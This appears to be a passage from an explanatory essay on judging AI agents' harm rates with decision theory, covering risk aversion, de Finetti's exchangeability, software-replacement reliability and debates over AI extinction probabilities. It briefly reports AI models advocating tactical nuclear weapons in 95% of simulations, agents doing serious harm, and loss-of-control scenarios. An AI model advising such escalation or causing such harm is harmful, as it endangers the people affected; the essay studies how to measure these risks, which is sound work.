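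The condition about wealth is strong. Thoma (2019) shows in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that once the colleague is $2,000 richer, an extra dollar can be worth at most 0.2% of what a dollar was worth to him before. If he would accept a single bet when richer, he may be able to refuse one now and accept a hundred without contradiction. In *Is risk aversion irrational?*, Stefánsson examines an argument that even moderate caution of this kind is irrational, and finds that it depends on an assumption that defenders of risk aversion should doubt.

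Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility is a rival theory that allows the colleague's choices. It starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much. With r(p) = p², a single bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 dollars, so he refuses it. A hundred bets together are worth about $4,155, so he accepts them.

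Thoma argues that this success undermines the theory. People face small risks throughout their lives, and someone who plans for the whole series and keeps to the plan will accept nearly every favourable bet, behaving almost exactly as if she were maximising expected utility. Someone who decides afresh each day, knowing that the hundredth bet is the last, will refuse them all, even though at the start she would have paid up to $4,005 to bind herself to accept them.

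Wilkinson replies in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that the convergence can take far longer than people have. He compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101, which has a higher expected number of cures, 1.01. The table shows how many times the choice must recur before various cautious people prefer to gamble every time.

| Attitude to risk | Repetitions needed |
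|---|---|
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 11 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p⁴ | 55 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p⁵ | Well over 1,000 |
| Expected utility, utility = √cures | More than 2,540 |
| Expected utility, utility = log(cures + 1) | 5,060 |
| Expected utility, exponential utility function | No number is enough |

The repeated choices need not be identical. Wilkinson proves that a long enough series of other gambles usually has the same effect, but for any given series, the effect disappears when the stakes are high enough. One of his examples is Harry Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons. A company that releases one very capable model may be closer to Truman's position than to the colleague's.

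### Shared faults and ruin

The bets in these arguments are independent. If a single coin decided all one hundred of Samuelson's bets, their expected gain would still be $5,000, but the colleague would have an even chance of losing $10,000. Similarly, a company may count its thousand deployments of an agent as a thousand bets, but they can fail together if every copy shares a fault. A backup system helps less than it seems to. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, call it unrealistic to assume that separately designed software channels fail independently.

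The long-run argument also fails when a loss can end the series. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives the example of a gambler with £1 whose utility equals her wealth. On each toss of a fair coin, she may stake everything, getting back three times her stake on heads and nothing on tails. Staking everything has the higher expected utility because it multiplies her expected wealth by 1.5. If she does this for ten tosses, her expected wealth is about £58, but she has a 1,023-in-1,024 chance of ending with nothing.

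Long-run arguments support expected utility best for routine tasks whose harms are small and independent of one another. For a single release, an evaluator can use degrees of belief, which Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* justifies without appealing to a long run. It argues that someone who never chooses a plan when another would certainly give her more of what she wants acts as if she weighted possible outcomes by their probabilities. Coherent beliefs can still be poor ones, so the evaluator also needs a way to learn from the past record.

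### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti showed how a believer in subjective probability can learn from frequencies. Suppose an evaluator judges an agent's trials exchangeable, so that her probability for any particular record depends only on how many harms it contains and not on their order. If she would make this judgement about an endless sequence of trials, then there is a set of weights μ over possible harm rates such that

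P(a particular record of n tasks with k harms) = ∫ hᵏ(1 − h)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(h)

The right-hand side averages the probability of the record over the possible values of h, where each probability is calculated as if the tasks were independent with a constant harm rate h. The evaluator therefore reasons as if harm had an unknown limiting frequency, and μ expresses her beliefs about it. She need not believe that h is a physical property of the agent.

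We can see why by comparing the tasks to balls in an urn. Suppose there will be N tasks, K of them harmful. If order carries no information, every arrangement of the K harms is equally likely, so observing the first n tasks is like drawing n balls without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them black. If N is much larger than n, putting each ball back would make almost no difference, so the draws are practically independent, each with probability K/N of being black. The evaluator is still uncertain about K/N, which becomes the limiting frequency as N grows.

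For example, her initial beliefs about h might carry as much weight as a record of one harm in 50 tasks. (Statisticians would use a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 49.) Her probability of harm on the next task, after k harms in n tasks, is then

(1 + k)/(50 + n)

An evaluator whose initial beliefs are equivalent to having seen one harm in 50 tasks starts with a probability of harm of 0.02, which falls to 2/2,000 = 0.001 after one harm in 1,950 further tasks. A colleague whose initial beliefs are equivalent to one harm in 500 tasks starts at 0.002 and ends at about 0.0008 after the same record. Their estimates initially differ by a factor of ten and end up differing by a factor of about 1.2. Each evaluator also has a probability of harm for the next task, which von Mises's frequency theory could not give them because it doesn't assign probabilities to single events.

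De Castro and Al-Najjar (2009), in *A Subjective Foundation of Objective Probability*, obtain the frequencies without assuming that the evaluator has probabilities. Her preferences between bets need only be transitive and continuous, meet a few similar conditions, and not depend on the order of the trials. She may leave some bets unranked. They prove that she must be indifferent between a bet that pays 1 if the first task is harmful and a payment equal to the long-run frequency of harm. She must also consider it negligibly possible that this frequency does not exist. They argue that, for such a person, it makes sense to define objective probability as a long-run frequency.

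This definition depends on a subjective judgement, since two people can disagree about which trials are alike. Exchangeability also doesn't determine how to weight the possible frequencies. One evaluator could average over them and another could rank options by the worst of them, as under maxmin expected utility. Judging an agent's tasks exchangeable also doesn't make its actual harm rate converge. An evaluator who made that judgement about the agent with doubling periods would be certain that its harm rate has a limit, although it has none.

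### Versions that are alike but not identical

One of the earlier agents did serious harm 3 times in the 1,000 tasks before an update and 9 times in the 1,000 tasks after it. If the evaluator regards all 2,000 tasks and the next one as exchangeable, she must make the same forecast for the next task as she would if the 9 harms had come first. Hardly anyone who knew about the update would make the same forecast in both cases, because the results after the update are better evidence about the current version.

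De Finetti's remedy, which he published in 1938, was partial exchangeability. The evaluator judges the tasks exchangeable within each version, but not between versions. Her beliefs then concern a pair of harm rates, h₁ for the old version and h₂ for the new one:

P(record) = ∫ h₁^k₁(1 − h₁)^(n₁−k₁) × h₂^k₂(1 − h₂)^(n₂−k₂) dμ(h₁, h₂)

An evaluator pools the records if she is certain that the old and new rates are equal, and ignores the old record if she thinks that knowing one rate would reveal nothing about the other. Most evaluators' views will fall between these two, and the old record alone cannot show how closely the rates are related, however long it is.

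Engineers in the nuclear industry have used a model of this kind, in which the failure rates of old and new systems all come from one unknown distribution. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, see two drawbacks. The assessor has to state her beliefs about every possible version of that distribution, and the systems must be truly similar, which is hard to show for software.

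When a change has no announced date, as with the server faults described earlier, the evaluator can assign probabilities to possible change points. Inoue and Yamada, in *On MTBF Estimation Based on a Change-Point Model for Software Reliability Assessment*, use change points to estimate the mean time between software failures.

In a simple case, an agent starts with a harm rate of 0.002, and before each task there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the rate rises permanently to 0.010. Each harm multiplies the odds that the rise has happened by 5, and each harmless task multiplies them by about 0.992. After a long harmless stretch, the evaluator's probability that the rate has risen levels off at about 1.2%, because each new task brings another chance of a rise. One harm raises it to 6%, a second in a row to 24%, and a third to 61%. Her probability of harm on the next task is then 0.0069, above the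 break-even rate of 0.006, so she should switch to the older tool. If she had put the chance of a rise at 1 in 100,000 per task, she would have waited for a fifth harm in a row.

### A record that counts only if nothing changed

A released update comes with a date, so the evaluator can put a single probability q on the claim that it changed nothing relevant to serious harm. Suppose the old version did serious harm once in 1,950 tasks, which gave her a rate of 0.001 above. If nothing relevant changed, she carries over everything she believed about the old version. If something did, she returns to her initial beliefs, with an average rate of 0.02. The new version's expected harm rate is

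0.001q + 0.02(1 − q)

This rate is below 0.006 only if q is more than about 0.74. At q = 0.9 the rate is 0.0029 and the new version is worth 0.755 per task. But if she thinks it as likely as not that the update mattered (q = 0.5), the rate is 0.0105 and she should keep the older tool, despite a record of nearly two thousand tasks with a single harm.

Testing the new version changes both her expected harm rate and q, because a clean result is more likely if nothing changed. With q initially at 0.5, 100 tests give these results:

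| Tests of the new version | Probability that nothing relevant changed | Expected harm rate | Expected utility per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.0105 | 0.38 |
| 100 with no harm | 0.73 | 0.0025 | 0.78 |
| 100 with one harm | 0.28 | 0.0100 | 0.40 |

To get the second row, she multiplies the initial odds of 1 by the ratio of the two chances of a clean test. These are 0.907 if nothing changed and 49/149, or 0.329, if something did, so the odds become 2.76. The old record reduces the number of clean tests she needs to bring the expected harm rate below 0.006 from 117 to 25. But a single harm in 100 tests is enough to reverse the decision.

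The evaluator could base q on earlier updates. The OpenAI figures described earlier would justify a higher q for unsafe help with self-harm, whose rate changed little from model to model, than for hateful content, whose rate varied widely. But choosing which past updates to count is another reference class problem, and few developers have released enough versions for a reliable frequency. The example is also crude because it allows only two possibilities, while many updates will change the harm rate slightly.

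### Replacing software with something thought to be better

Engineers who certify safety-critical software faced this problem long before AI agents existed. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates that designers aim for, such as one failure in a billion hours for aircraft systems. By the rule of three, an evaluator would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. They also noted that a clean record gives little assurance about future performance to someone without strong prior beliefs. If she initially treats every harm rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then sees n harmless tasks, her probability that the next n will also be harmless is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is only slightly more than one half for large n.

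Arguing that a new system is at least as good as one with a long record can reduce the amount of testing needed. Regulators already accept such arguments. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before.

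Littlewood and colleagues work out what such an argument can support when the assessor makes only two judgements. In one example, she is 99% sure that the old system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse than the old. Many sets of beliefs fit these two judgements, and the researchers find the one that gives the new system the highest expected probability of failure.

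| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 |

In the worst case before testing, the 1% doubt about the old system and the 10% doubt about the new one add up to an 11% chance that the new system always fails. Ten clean tests rule out constant failure, so the worst case becomes an 11% chance, before testing, that the new system fails on about one demand in ten. Such a system would pass ten tests 37% of the time. More tests lower the suspected failure rate, but the result never falls below 0.001, because the two judgements don't support a better figure.

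If "failure" means serious harm, ten clean tests would put the evaluator in the running example under her break-even rate of 0.006, almost entirely because she is 90% confident that the new version is no worse. With 50% confidence, the same calculation gives about 0.028 after ten clean tests, and she would need nearly 60 to get below 0.006. Littlewood and colleagues have in mind replacements where the task and surroundings stay the same, such as a new protection system for the same nuclear plant. A new version of a general-purpose agent is often used for new kinds of work, so 90% confidence would be harder to justify.

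They warn against a shortcut that looks cautious but is too optimistic. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might apply her beliefs about the old one to it unchanged, then update them on the new tests. Those beliefs allow for some very unreliable systems, which clean tests would quickly rule out. If the developer has improved exactly those cases from very bad to mediocre, the new system is better, but its faults are harder to find. In one example with an average prior failure rate of about 0.001, the shortcut gives a failure rate of 0.00008 after 10,000 clean tests, while the worst case is 0.00014.

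### Probabilities for events with no precedent

All of these methods need a predecessor or a defensible prior distribution. Some proposed harms, such as human extinction caused by AI, have no predecessor. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on numerical estimates of that risk.

They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is a record of similar events, but they think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too unlike the loss of control over an AI system to provide one. The second is a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has observed one, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. No comparable theory covers technology and governance.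 The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees that past data cannot settle the question. Extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would apply to current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

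Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can identify the best forecasters of rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. They conclude that overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice.

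That conclusion is too strong. Someone who looked only at the cautious forecaster's 1% forecasts would find that about 0.5% of those events happened. Roughly 3,000 such forecasts would be enough to reveal the error, which would require about 300,000 forecasts in all. The practical problem remains because those events would be ordinary rare ones, and skill in predicting them might not carry over to extinction.

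Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities, and they object only to restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify. Even so, the podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), one of the replies that defend the use of numbers, accuses their essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning.

Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, makes a more practical case in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*: putting numbers on risks makes it clear what would change people's minds. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid, and would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand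 already implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. Hickman does not mention the inconsistency, but it supports her point, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

Hickman also values how forecasts change over time. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. But forecasters can build a record on such questions because the outcome is soon known, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction in that way.

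By 2026 the estimates were no closer. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Lohn thinks asking for a single probability is part of the problem, because it mixes randomness with ignorance. He describes a die with one face showing a star, two blank faces and three that nobody has seen. The known star supports a "belief" of 1/6 that a star will come up. The "plausibility" of a star is 4/6, since only the two blank faces count against it. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the visible faces.

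Similarly, an estimate of 0.25 for a catastrophe could come from someone with strong evidence on both sides, whose belief and plausibility are both 0.25, or from someone with almost no evidence, whose belief is 0.001 and whose plausibility is 0.997. Policymakers should probably respond differently to these two people, but they can't distinguish them by the estimate alone. Even knowing both belief and plausibility isn't enough to decide what to do. An official who prepared for the worst plausible case would treat the catastrophe as almost certain in the second case, precisely because that person knows so little.

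Developers and governments can measure something narrower. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 and AISI's attack rates for Astra are frequencies of specific behaviours in responses or simulated runs. Lohn cites similar results, including one in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. Estimating the probability of a nuclear war from such a frequency would require knowing how real crises will develop and how often leaders will follow a model's advice.

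How much the disagreement matters depends on the decision. A comment on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends first finding the probability at which people would change what they do. Suppose a precaution lowers utility by 1 unit and halves the chance p of a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000. It is worth taking if 1,000 × p/2 is more than 1, so p must be above 0.002. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert would both take it, although their probabilities differ by a factor of eight. If the precaution lowered utility by 50 units, the threshold would be 0.1 and both would refuse it.

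Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that are useful even if the risk is negligible. Their rule would exclude the cheap precaution in the example above unless it had other benefits. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader's comment under the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Another reader points out that a policymaker also needs to know how much a given measure would change the risk. The example assumes that the precaution halves the risk, but a real government would have to estimate that effect, with no more precedent than it has for the risk itself.
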